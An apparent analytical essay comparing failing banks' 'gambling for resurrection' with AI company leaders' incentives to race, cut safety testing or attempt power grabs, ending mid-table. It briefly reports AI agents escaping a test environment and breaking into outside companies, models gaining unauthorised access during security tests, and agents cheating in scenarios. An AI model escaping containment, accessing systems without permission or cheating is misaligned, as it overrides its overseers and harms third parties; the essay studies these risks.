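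### Four kinds of failure

Suppose the head of a failing firm has a reputation worth 100 to her, counting future jobs, pay and other people's respect. The firm has a 5% chance of recovering if she waits and a 20% chance if she gambles. If she waits and it recovers, she keeps the full 100. Her choice depends on how much she would keep in the other three outcomes.

| Case | After an honest failure | After a failed gamble | After a successful gamble | Average if she waits | Average if she gambles |
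|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People blame bad luck | 60 | 10 | 100 | 62 | 28 |
| People blame incompetence | 10 | 10 | 100 | 14.5 | 28 |
| The gamble stays hidden | 60 | 60 | 100 | 62 | 68 |
| Success excuses the gamble | 20 | 10 | 100 | 24 | 28 |
| Success does not excuse it | 20 | 10 | 40 | 24 | 16 |

Someone who expects to lose will hold off gambling if people would blame an honest failure on bad luck, because her reputation would mostly survive that failure and gambling puts it at risk. Regulators can create a similar situation for banks by helping those hit by a general downturn and closing those that were badly run. In theory this makes owners more careful, as Sharma explains in *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard* (2022). But between 1984 and 1989 the thrift insurer often helped failed thrifts whatever had caused their losses, so owners gained little if their thrift failed because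 of a downturn rather than bad management.

If people would blame her for any failure, she gambles, like the wartime president in Downs and Rocke's argument.

A hidden gamble is tempting even when people forgive failure, because they will also forgive a gambler who fails without being exposed. In the example, she would wait if the chance of exposure after a failure were above 15%. But if people would treat even an honest failure as incompetence, exposure would do her no further harm and so would not deter her.

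The last two rows differ only in how people would treat a win. Fred Smith told the story of his trip to Las Vegas for decades without harming his reputation. An actor who expects similar leniency has more reason to gamble than one whose colleagues would condemn the decision even if it worked. But colleagues can condemn a gamble only if they find out about it, and people rarely investigate successes.

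### Borrowers with a record to protect

The best-known economic model of reputation and risk, in Diamond's (1989) *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets*, assumes that lenders can see whether a firm has ever defaulted but not which projects it chose. Some firms have only safe projects, some have only risky ones, and some can choose. Lenders cannot tell them apart at first, so they charge every new firm a high interest rate. Firms with risky projects gradually default and drop out, and the rate falls for those that remain.

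For example, suppose a firm borrows 100 each year. A safe project returns 120 for certain. A risky one returns 160 half the time and nothing otherwise, so it loses money on average. An established firm that has to repay 105 keeps 15 from the safe project and an average of 27.5 from the risky one. If it had only one year left, it would take the risk. But a default would end its access to credit, so it plays safe if a clean record is worth more than 25. At a discount rate of 10%, earning 15 a year indefinitely is worth 150, so the firm chooses the safe project.

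A new firm that has to repay 118 keeps 2 from the safe project and an average of 21 from the risky one. It would choose the safe project only if its record were worth more than 38. If it expected to keep paying that rate, the record would be worth at most about 35, so it gambles. Diamond shows that firms that can choose between projects may therefore take risks when they are young, then switch to safe projects if they survive. They return to risky ones near the end of their horizon, when a good record has few years left to be useful.

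Safe projects in this model never fail, so a firm can always protect its record by choosing one. A failing firm may not have that option. If the established firm's safe project returned only 100, the firm could not repay 105 and would default anyway. Its record would then be an extra reason to gamble, because only the risky project could preserve it. Franchise value has the same effect on an insolvent bank that can recover only by gambling.

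### Managers who want to look successful

In *Managerial Conservatism, Project Choice, and Debt*, Hirshleifer and Thakor (1992) argue that managers who are building a reputation favour safer projects than their shareholders would. If outsiders can see only whether a project succeeded, such a manager will prefer a 90% chance of earning 10 to a 50% chance of earning 30, although the second project earns more on average. This caution protects lenders, and it can benefit shareholders too if lenders respond by charging less interest.

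In this example, a manager who cares about their reputation picks whichever project is more likely to look like a success. In a healthy firm that is usually the safe project, but in a failing firm it can be the gamble.

### What happens to executives after a failure

How much an executive has to lose by gambling depends partly on what happens to executives whose firms fail. Stuart Gilson's *Management Turnover and Financial Distress* (1989) studied American companies whose shares performed very badly between 1979 and 1984. In any given year, 52% of those in default, bankrupt or renegotiating their debts replaced a senior manager, compared with 19% of those unprofitable but not in distress. The managers who left distressed companies did not work for another exchange-listed company for at least three years.

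More recent evidence is less bleak for chief executives. In *How Costly is Corporate Bankruptcy for the CEO?* (2016), Eckbo, Thorburn and Wang followed the chief executives of 322 large American companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1996 and 2007. 86% of those in charge three years before the filing had left by the end of the year after the company emerged from bankruptcy. But about a third of the original group either kept their jobs or became executives elsewhere, and their median change in pay was zero.

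The other two thirds left executive work. Their median loss of pay up to age 65 was worth $7.2 million, or 4.6 times their old annual pay. That is an upper limit on the cost of the bankruptcy, since some retired by choice. Executives also lost money on their shares. Among those who stayed until the year of the filing, the median holding fell from $11 million to $2 million in two years, and most did not sell out in advance.

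These losses give executives a strong reason to keep a healthy company away from bankruptcy. Once bankruptcy is likely, the same losses become a reason to gamble, unless executives would lose even more after a failed gamble. One hint that they might is that chief executives in the study were more likely to lose their jobs, and to leave executive work altogether, if their company faced allegations of financial fraud. Boards and creditors therefore distinguish between failures, at least when one involves suspected dishonesty, though a reckless but legal investment policy is harder to recognise.

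Lost income is also an imperfect measure of lost reputation, because an executive whose skills do not transfer would earn less even if nobody blamed him. The Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2022) describes three possible causes of the lost income: less able people may have been running the companies that failed, their skills may have been useful only there, or other employers may have regarded them as tainted.

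In Sweden, a bankruptcy filing automatically ends the chief executive's employment and puts the company up for auction, but the chief executive may be rehired. Eckbo and Thorburn's *Control Benefits and CEO Discipline in Automatic Bankruptcy Auctions* reports that these executives' median income loss was 40%. It argues that managers who value their reputation and enjoy running the company have a reason to resist the risks that shareholders want, even when they may be about to lose their jobs. The chance of being rehired acts like a higher loser's payoff, because failure may not remove them for good.

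### Closing weak banks early

American bank supervisors had wide discretion in the 1980s, and Congress had itself urged them to be lenient. By 1991, according to the FDIC's *Banking Legislation and Regulation*, lawmakers were no longer willing to let them choose whether to keep weak banks afloat. The law passed that year introduced **prompt corrective action**, which sorts banks into five categories by their capital and requires tougher measures as capital falls. For most banks, the original thresholds for capital as a share of total assets worked roughly as follows:

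- Below 4%, the bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital.
- Below 3%, regulators must also take stronger steps, such as making it sell new shares, capping its deposit rates or replacing its managers.
- At 2% or less, they must normally close it within 90 days.

The last rule is meant to shut a bank while it can still repay everyone. In the worked example with debts of 100, it applies when assets fall to about 102, so the insurer should lose nothing if the accounts are right. But owners with no franchise to protect prefer the losing bet whenever assets are below 107.5 (capital of 7%), and the first restrictions don't apply until assets fall to about 104. Between those two levels, a bank has an incentive to gamble and is still free to grow.

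The rules faced no serious test until 2007, because few banks failed in the good years before. GAO's *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011), a review by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, assessed how the rules performed in the crisis that followed. More than 300 banks failed, at an estimated cost of almost $60 billion to the deposit insurance fund. The 157 that failed in 2010 had assets of about $93 billion and cost the fund $24 billion, or 26 cents per dollar of assets.

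Every bank that failed after falling below the capital thresholds caused a loss to the fund. As a share of assets, these losses were similar to those at banks that failed without going through the process. Closing banks at 2% therefore did not protect the insurer as intended. The rules may still have helped, since the comparison leaves out any banks that survived because the rules made them raise capital.

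The main weakness was the reliance on capital. Bad loans, poor earnings and weak management usually appear before a bank reports the losses that reduce its capital. GAO found that measures of loan quality and cash reserves helped predict which banks would fail, and were better than capital at identifying those that failed without going through the process. Silicon Valley Bank, which dropped its hedges in 2022, still counted as well capitalised shortly before it collapsed.

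Supervisors often knew about the trouble anyway. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for more than a year on average. Supervisors had the power to act on such warnings, but they often did nothing or waited until the last few days before the bank failed or crossed a capital threshold. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (2011) concluded that regulators had applied the compulsory rules properly, and attributed the disappointing results to the speed of the downturn and the rules' capital-based design. The two reviews are compatible because supervisors took the steps the law required but did not always take the earlier steps it allowed.

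An examiner can stop a gamble only by spotting it while the bank's reported capital still looks adequate, and only with the power to halt new lending on that evidence. Of the 29 experts GAO surveyed, 23 wanted to change the rules, and the proposal they favoured most was to take more account of each bank's risks. An earlier trigger for intervention would catch more gamblers, but it would also restrict some banks that would have recovered without help.

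### Directors near insolvency

Company directors normally run a firm for its shareholders. When the firm is close to insolvency, this can mean taking a bad bet with the creditors' money. William Allen, a Delaware judge, illustrated the problem in a footnote to *Credit Lyonnais v. Pathe* (1991).

His imaginary company owes bondholders $12 million, and its only asset is a court judgment for $51 million, which the other side has appealed. The company has a 25% chance of winning the appeal and collecting the full $51 million, a 70% chance of having the award cut to $4 million, and a 5% chance of getting nothing. The judgment is therefore worth $15.55 million on average. The other side offers to settle for $17.5 million.

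The company should accept the $17.5 million offer, because the appeal is worth only $15.55 million on average. But the shareholders would receive just $5.5 million of the settlement after the bondholders took their $12 million. Refusing would give the shareholders a 25% chance of $39 million, worth $9.75 million on average, and would reduce the bondholders' average payoff from $12 million to $5.8 million. Allen concluded that directors should consider the company as a whole, and so should accept any offer above $15.55 million and refuse any below it.

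In the case itself, this reasoning protected cautious managers. The film company MGM was close to insolvency, and Allen found that its managers had acted properly in resisting quick asset sales that its controlling shareholder wanted. But the ruling allowed managers to be cautious without requiring it, and later Delaware decisions gave creditors little help. In 2007 the state's supreme court ruled that creditors cannot bring their own claims against directors for breach of duty, though they can sue on the company's behalf if it is insolvent. In *Quadrant v. Vertin* (2014), another Delaware judge dismissed a claim against directors who had allegedly adopted a riskier investment strategy at an insolvent company for its owner's benefit.

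British law requires more of directors. In *BTI v. Sequana* (2022), the UK Supreme Court held that they must consider creditors' interests once the company is insolvent or close to it, or once insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. A real but smaller risk of insolvency does not trigger the duty. Directors should give creditors' interests more weight as the company's position worsens, and put them first once insolvent liquidation or administration is inevitable.

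That case shows how slowly this restraint works. In May 2009 AWA paid its parent company, Sequana, a dividend of €135 million, even though AWA might later have to pay a large bill for cleaning up a polluted American river. AWA entered insolvency proceedings in 2018, and the final judgment came in 2022. The creditors' side lost because insolvency had been neither imminent nor probable when AWA paid the dividend.

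Directors can notice a gamble early because they approve it or carry it out. The law leaves them to restrain themselves, under the threat that a liquidator may later obtain the records and sue them. That threat is weak if the directors expect to win the gamble, have little money of their own or can present the decision as an honest business judgement.

### Making bankers pay

Another approach is to make a bank's managers or owners pay some of its debts if it fails. Nobody then has to detect the gamble in advance, because they owe the money whether or not anyone noticed it. Courts only need the power to collect, and the managers or owners need enough money to pay.

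In nineteenth-century New England, new laws protected a married woman's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the law passed. A banker who married later could therefore keep more of his household's wealth if his bank failed. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, compared New England banks between 1867 and 1880 and found that those whose managers had married after such a law borrowed more relative to their capital and made more risky and fraudulent loans. These banks were also slower to recognise losses and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873–78.

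Bankers who married after a law may have differed in other ways, for example by being younger. But the effects were largest for bankers whose liability had fallen the most, which age alone would not easily explain. The slow recognition of losses is also what one would expect from bankers waiting for a recovery at other people's expense.

Many American bank shareholders also faced **double liability** before the 1930s. If the bank failed, the holder of a share with a face value of $100 might have to pay up to another $100 towards its debts. Salter, Veetil and White (2017) review the evidence in *Reducing Banks' Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability*, a report for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and favour bringing double liability back. One study they cite found that banks under stricter liability rules held fewer risky assets and were less likely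 to buy more of them when their net worth fell. The second result is close to a direct test of gambling for resurrection. Two other studies found that shareholders with extra liability more often closed a failing bank voluntarily, before it could lose more of their money.

Extra liability deters owners whose bank has just become insolvent, but the same liability can fail to deter them once the shortfall is larger. Suppose the owners of the earlier bank, with debts of 100 and the original losing bet, have no franchise to protect but must pay up to 10 if the bank fails. With assets of 99, waiting costs them 1 and betting costs them 2.2 on average, so they wait. With assets of 95, waiting costs them 5 but betting costs only 3 on average, because a win would spare them the bill and their losses stop at 10. They would refuse the bet only if they were liable for more than 12.5.

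Double liability also did not prevent the mass bank failures of the early 1930s, when depositors in suspended banks lost about a fifth of their money. Congress began to abolish double liability in 1933, the year it created federal deposit insurance. The older evidence comes from a time when most depositors were uninsured and so had reason to watch their banks. It shows that double liability reduced risk alongside that scrutiny, but not how well double liability would work without it.

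### Creditors and boards

Uninsured creditors can refuse to renew their loans, but only if they notice the gamble before the money is gone, and they usually know less than supervisors do. The threat of a run can also push a troubled firm to hide its losses, as happened at FTX. Creditors gain more control after a bankruptcy filing, but that is too late to prevent a gamble that has already failed. When the electronics company Recoton filed in 2003, the lenders who financed it through bankruptcy insisted on a new chief executive, according to Eckbo, Thorburn and Wang.

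An independent board could act much sooner, because it can question a plan before anyone carries it out and dismiss the person behind it. David Erkens, Mingyi Hung and Pedro Matos studied 296 financial firms during the 2007–08 crisis and found that those with more independent boards raised more new equity. The new equity made lenders safer at the expense of existing shareholders, whose returns were worse, which is the opposite of gambling for resurrection. But a board needs accurate information and the votes to remove a chief executive. Bankman-Fried controlled his companies, and John Ray told the bankruptcy court that many of them had never held a board meeting.

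## Are AI company leaders in the position of a failing bank?

At the start of December 2026, none of the leading AI companies looked like an insolvent bank. OpenAI came closest, because it was losing money quickly and having trouble raising more, but it was still seeking investment at a valuation of more than a trillion dollars. The stronger parallels with a failing bank are that some people in the industry expect second place to be worth very little, and that the public would bear most of the harm from a dangerous AI system.

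### Is failure near?

OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). In the third quarter it had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion. It lowered the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by November 6, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu. At the cash use expected for 2027, the full $20 billion would last six months.

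OpenAI needs growth to attract more money, and its growth stalled in the autumn. Its annualised revenue stayed near $50 billion for two months, partly because the GPT-6.2 models it released in November disappointed customers. Huxiu puts that revenue at almost 20% below the internal forecast. Investors also became warier of AI. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Dina reports that OpenAI, which was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, might have to go public at a lower one.

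Even at half that valuation, OpenAI's owners would have far more to lose than those of the imaginary bank with assets of 95 and debts of 100. But most of the valuation is franchise value, because investors are paying for profits the company has yet to make. That value could shrink quickly if investors decided OpenAI had fallen behind for good.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has more room for error. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). In November it raised over $100 billion more by selling shares to the public, even though AI shares were falling.

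Anthropic's weakness is the computing power it has promised to buy. Tully counts contracts worth $630 billion, of which Anthropic cannot cancel about 70%, or $441 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, and at that rate $441 billion is more than six years of revenue. These payments work much like debt, since Anthropic must make them even if its customers leave. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, explains that failing to meet some obligations could also put Anthropic in default on others. A rich AI company could therefore become distressed within a few years if its revenue stopped growing.

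Google, Meta and SpaceX pay for AI partly with profits from other businesses. Google's parent company, Alphabet, increased its operating profit by 30% in a year (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). It still invested 21% more than its operations brought in (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026) and sold shares and bonds worth $41 billion. Meta also spent more cash than it earned (Gerut, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, 2026).

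SpaceX, which owns the maker of the Grok models, had its first operating profit since it went public in June. But analysts expect its debt to rise from about $51 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*.

The figures in the table are for the third quarter of 2026 unless otherwise noted. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its spending on buildings and equipment.

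| Company | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Free cash flow | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion | −$13.5 billion | −$45 billion expected for 2026 | Dina |
| Anthropic | $16.8 billion | −$0.6 billion | +$3.5 billion in the first half of 2026 | Mowshowitz; Dina; Tully |
| Alphabet | $127.6 billion | $40.6 billion | −$9.1 billion | Xinhua; Rijo |
| Meta | $64.6 billion | $13.0 billion | −$2.1 billion | Gerut |
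| SpaceX | $14.6 billion | $2.8 billion | no figure | Gerut |

Alphabet and Meta have negative cash flow because they chose to build data centres quickly. They could slow down and still have profitable businesses, whereas an insolvent bank cannot become solvent by lending less.

Sebastian Raschka estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best model from Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, was about three months behind the best public American ones in early December. In November the United States tightened its rules on foreign data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. If Moonshot loses access to those data centres entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*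 (2026). That could leave it moderately far behind, the position in which a contestant is most tempted to gamble.

### Do leaders think the race is decisive?

A leader who is not close to bankruptcy may still see defeat as ruin. On September 8, 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America could not pause AI development because China would not. If China pulled ahead, he added, "nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Taken literally, this means the loser's payoff is zero.

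Company leaders usually make narrower claims. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the *Access* podcast in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the bigger risk. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said in its 2026 filing for investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Both Zuckerberg and Anthropic treated falling behind as very damaging, but neither said that a company that fell behind could never recover.

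Others fear spending too much, which suggests they think they have something to lose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that his company held back on buying computing power because misjudging its growth by a year could bankrupt it. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, privately questioned whether the company could pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow faster, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*.

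Some people at AI companies also have a less selfish reason to race. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that its staff understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first". They believed that no rival would act as responsibly (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Someone who believes a rival's victory would endanger everyone expects a low payoff from losing, however much money he would keep.

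Racing does not always make sense even on that view. Suppose the head of a company thinks his AI would have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and his rival's would have a 25% chance. If he holds back, he has only a 10% chance of winning, so the overall risk is 24%. If he races, he has a 50% chance of winning, which would lower the risk to 20% if racing had no other effect. But racing leaves both companies less time for safety work. If that adds more than 4 percentage points to the risk from each company's AI, holding back is safer, even though he is right that his rival's AI is more dangerous.

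### What second place is worth

The lead has changed hands several times. According to Axios, OpenAI looked unstoppable until autumn 2025, when Google's Gemini models overtook it. By spring 2026 Anthropic was earning more from businesses than OpenAI was, but OpenAI then closed much of the gap in coding tools. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to great acclaim, but by November its growth had stalled.

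These reversals matter because an insolvent bank's owners hold back only if they have a chance of recovering without the gamble. An AI company that has fallen behind can often recover by releasing a better model a few months later. Axios reports that many people in the industry are betting on several winners, and that one investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic worried more about a single company becoming dominant.

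Valuations give a rough idea of what second place is worth. OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when Anthropic's shares were worth $1.4 trillion, which put OpenAI at about 89% of Anthropic's value. In the earlier example, a contestant 10 points behind gambled only if defeat would leave her with less than 39% of what victory was worth. By that standard, OpenAI should play safe. But the comparison favors OpenAI, because its valuation was only a target, and one investor in both companies said their valuations should be more than 20% apart. Both valuations also include the chance of winning later, so if one company gained a permanent lead, the other's value could fall much further.

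Even then, the losing company's leaders would probably be rich. Someone with 1% of a company worth $1.4 trillion has $14 billion on paper, and would still have $1.4 billion if the shares lost 90% of their value. But money may not be what these leaders care about most, and having a lot to lose did not stop Bankman-Fried from endangering a company worth $32 billion.

Large companies can also profit from their rivals' success. SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $7.6 billion in the third quarter, some of it from renting computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Gerut. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If customers preferred Claude to Gemini, Google would lose some business but might still earn money from sales of Claude.

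All of this could change if AI begins to do most AI research, because a small lead might then grow instead of disappearing when a rival releases its next model. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", and Mowshowitz describes self-improving AI as Anthropic's core business plan. The frequent changes of leader in 2025 and 2026 show that leads were temporary then, but they are weaker evidence about how long a lead would last once AI can improve itself. An executive who expects such a race could think second place worthless even while running a rich company.

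### Who bears the loss?

If a company built a data centre that nobody needed, its shareholders would bear most of the cost, along with its lenders and suppliers if it failed. Harm from a dangerous AI system would reach far beyond these groups. Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from an AI catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If a company worth $1.4 trillion caused $3 trillion of uninsured damage, the victims would be left with at least $1.6 trillion of losses even if courts gave them the entire company. Limited liability would protect the company's owners from having to cover those remaining losses, as it does for the owners of a bank.

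The comparison fails if AI destroys humanity, an outcome Amodei has given a 10% to 25% chance. A banker can walk away from a failed bank, but the head of an AI company would die with everyone else. That prospect should deter a leader who thinks holding back would lower the risk. The comparison fits lesser disasters better, such as a large cyberattack, because the public could suffer great harm while the company's leaders stayed safe and rich.

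### Who can say no?

Several of these companies have arranged their shares so that investors cannot overrule the people in charge. Anthropic's seven founders control it through a special share, and Mowshowitz notes that they and the employees can together overrule the trust meant to guard its mission. Meta plans to sell non-voting shares, which would raise cash while protecting Zuckerberg's control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

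OpenAI has no equivalent of insured deposits, so it must still persuade investors to fund its losses, and in the autumn many hesitated. This limits how much it can spend, but their doubts were mostly about growth rather than safety. A company short of money could respond by releasing a product sooner.

Employees have some power because the companies would struggle to replace them. More than 1,300 people at AI companies signed a July 2026 letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for ways to slow AI development. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that it could lose staff if they felt it was not living up to its values. Few depositors or creditors know as much about a bank as these employees know about AI models. But a researcher who resigns does not stop the project, and someone less worried may take the job.

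Governments could stop a dangerous project if they knew about it and wanted to. The American government became more involved in April 2026, after Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. But Bessent's remarks suggest that officials may see a pause as more dangerous than continuing. Similarly, a bank supervisor who feared foreign banks more than insolvent domestic ones would probably close fewer insolvent domestic banks.

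### Did companies that fell behind take more risk?

If the theory applies to AI companies, they should take more risk after losing ground than before. OpenAI's spending plans fit this prediction. In February 2026 it told investors it would spend around $600 billion on computing power, and by July the figure was $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Between those dates, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales to businesses.

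However, companies in strong positions also spent more. Alphabet's investment reached a record as its cloud revenue doubled, and Anthropic signed most of its huge computing contracts while growing very fast. Meta, which released its first frontier model only in October 2026, expected to spend almost twice as much as in 2025, but so did the industry as a whole. OpenAI expected to use less cash in total under its July plan than under its earlier one. It may have bet more because it expected more revenue rather than because it was desperate.

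Some of OpenAI's responses were cautious. In February 2026 it began showing advertisements in ChatGPT, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called a last resort (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Many users disliked them, but the advertisements brought in money without making the models more dangerous. This is similar to a distressed bank cutting its dividend.

Cutting safety testing is closer to the kind of gamble that matters to the public. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models from several months to days, in part because of competition. That month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro a few weeks earlier and took about three weeks to publish a safety report. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and took about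 six weeks to publish one. OpenAI was still widely regarded as the leader, while Google and xAI were behind, so the cases show competitive pressure across the industry, not just on companies trying to catch up.

The companies' published safety policies show a similar pattern. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to announce any such change first and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models whenever its own safeguards were not ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such a commitment made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. OpenAI was in the lead and Anthropic was gaining on its rivals when they made these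 changes, but both seem to have worried about what would happen if they held back alone. In some race models, the front-runner likewise cuts safety for fear of the runner-up.

Tests of finished models reveal even less about motive. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measured how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios. The best and worst results it reported, and those in between, were:

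| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Grok's poor result is weak evidence that laggards neglect safety. OpenAI was losing ground commercially when it released the model that cheated least, and Google made both the worst model in the table and one of the better ones. A model may cheat often because its developer rushed or used different training methods, or because the model is small and cheap. The tracker also covers only one kind of misbehaviour in one period, so it cannot show whether any company became less careful after falling behind.

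Serious incidents happened both at OpenAI, which was behind in the race, and at Anthropic, which was ahead in early June according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Anthropic later disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, as Mills reports.

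### Calls for a slowdown

Several AI company leaders asked for slower AI development in 2026. A gambler for resurrection would have little reason to do this, because he needs a big win and rules that slow development might prevent one. On June 4, Anthropic called for a way to pause development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Later that summer, Altman said he had discussed with White House officials the need to "pace" AI as models became more capable. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes.

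Some of these calls were also convenient. Anthropic was ahead in early June, and a pause would have helped it stay there. Pachocki wrote his essay three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Altman spoke when OpenAI was behind Anthropic in sales to businesses. A pause could have kept OpenAI from catching up, but it would also have stopped Anthropic from pulling further ahead.

A company gives up little by asking everyone to slow down if it will not slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as ruling out acting alone, except to let in independent evaluators. According to Axios, New York legislator Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had lobbied against mandatory outside audits in several states. Pausing alone is stronger evidence of caution. Altman said that the July break-in forced OpenAI to pause training, which must have set it back in the race with its competitors. But Nolan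 reports that on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, so the pause was short.

### A failed company that went to court

Character.AI, which ran companion chatbots, is an AI company that failed. Once worth over $1 billion, it announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said the sale would not include the accounts or data of users under 18.

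As far as the public knows, Character.AI did not make a last desperate bet. It may not have had one to make, because a companion app is unlikely to have a single product that could pay for its lawsuits and win back its users. Its managers may also have taken earlier risks that have not come to light. The case shows that an AI company can close in an orderly way. A court would find it harder to deal with a company that thought it was a few months from building superhuman AI, because its leaders would have a strong reason to delay the filing until they had tried to build it.

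### Is it a race at all?

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that AI development is a race in the relevant sense only if going fast best serves each builder's own interests. Many people building AI quickly does not show that it does. Grace compares them to cities that each hurry to pull a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers. If they contain soldiers, a city gains nothing by pulling its horse in first, and has no reason to hurry just because other cities are hurrying.

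The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion, mainly about states, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that racing would make a catastrophe much more likely, partly by leaving too little time for safety research and partly by making nuclear powers less secure. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, and they think cooperation between states, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, could secure most of the benefits at much lower risk.

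If they are right, leaders who would gamble to avoid second place overestimate how bad it would be to lose, since the winner would not control everything. These leaders also underestimate the chance of ruin. But the argument is weaker for the ordinary commercial race, where companies gain from being ahead even if no one can gain a permanent lead. Business customers avoid long contracts so that they can switch to whichever model is best, and OpenAI's growth stalled after a disappointing release.

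The main reply is that people can act on a belief that they are in a race even if the belief is false. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb thought they were racing Nazi Germany, which in 1942 decided against a serious bomb programme. In the late 1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 American intelligence concluded that the Soviets had four such missiles, while the United States had about forty.

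This reply does not contradict Grace, who separates what people are doing from what would be in their interest. But it does mean that the leader of an AI company could gamble because they misjudge how a rival is doing or what losing would mean. The owners of an insolvent bank are usually right that they have little left to lose, so better information would not make them more careful. An AI company's leader might act more carefully after learning that a rival was not about to gain a permanent lead, or that coming second would leave them with more than they had feared.

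## Would an AI company leader who expects to lose try to seize power?

The head of an AI company could gamble by cutting safety work to catch up with a rival. A much more extreme gamble would be a **power grab**, which is an attempt by a person or small group to take control of a state or a comparable institution by illegitimate means. There is a reassuring argument that no company leader would try this:

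1. AI company leaders value their wealth, their standing and their allies.
2. An attempted power grab would probably fail, and failure would cost them all three.
3. So they will not attempt one.

Daniel Filan uses part of this argument in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with a researcher who studies the risk. Filan says the heads of AI companies seem to have "relatively cushy lives", which gives them a lot to lose.

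The conclusion holds only if leaders would keep what they value by holding back. A leader who expects to lose it anyway is like an executive whose reputation would not survive even an honest failure. But most AI company leaders would still be very rich if they came second, so this objection applies mainly to those who care more about control or status than about money.

### Motive and means

Suppose a successful power grab is worth 100 to a leader and a failed one is worth 0. The leader gains by trying if the chance of success times 100 is more than the value of holding back, which for a leader who is losing is whatever losing is worth to them. The numbers below are invented, and the chances of success are probably far higher than any company has today.

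| Position | Chance of success | Average from an attempt | Payoff from holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure front-runner | 30% | 30 | 80 | Hold back |
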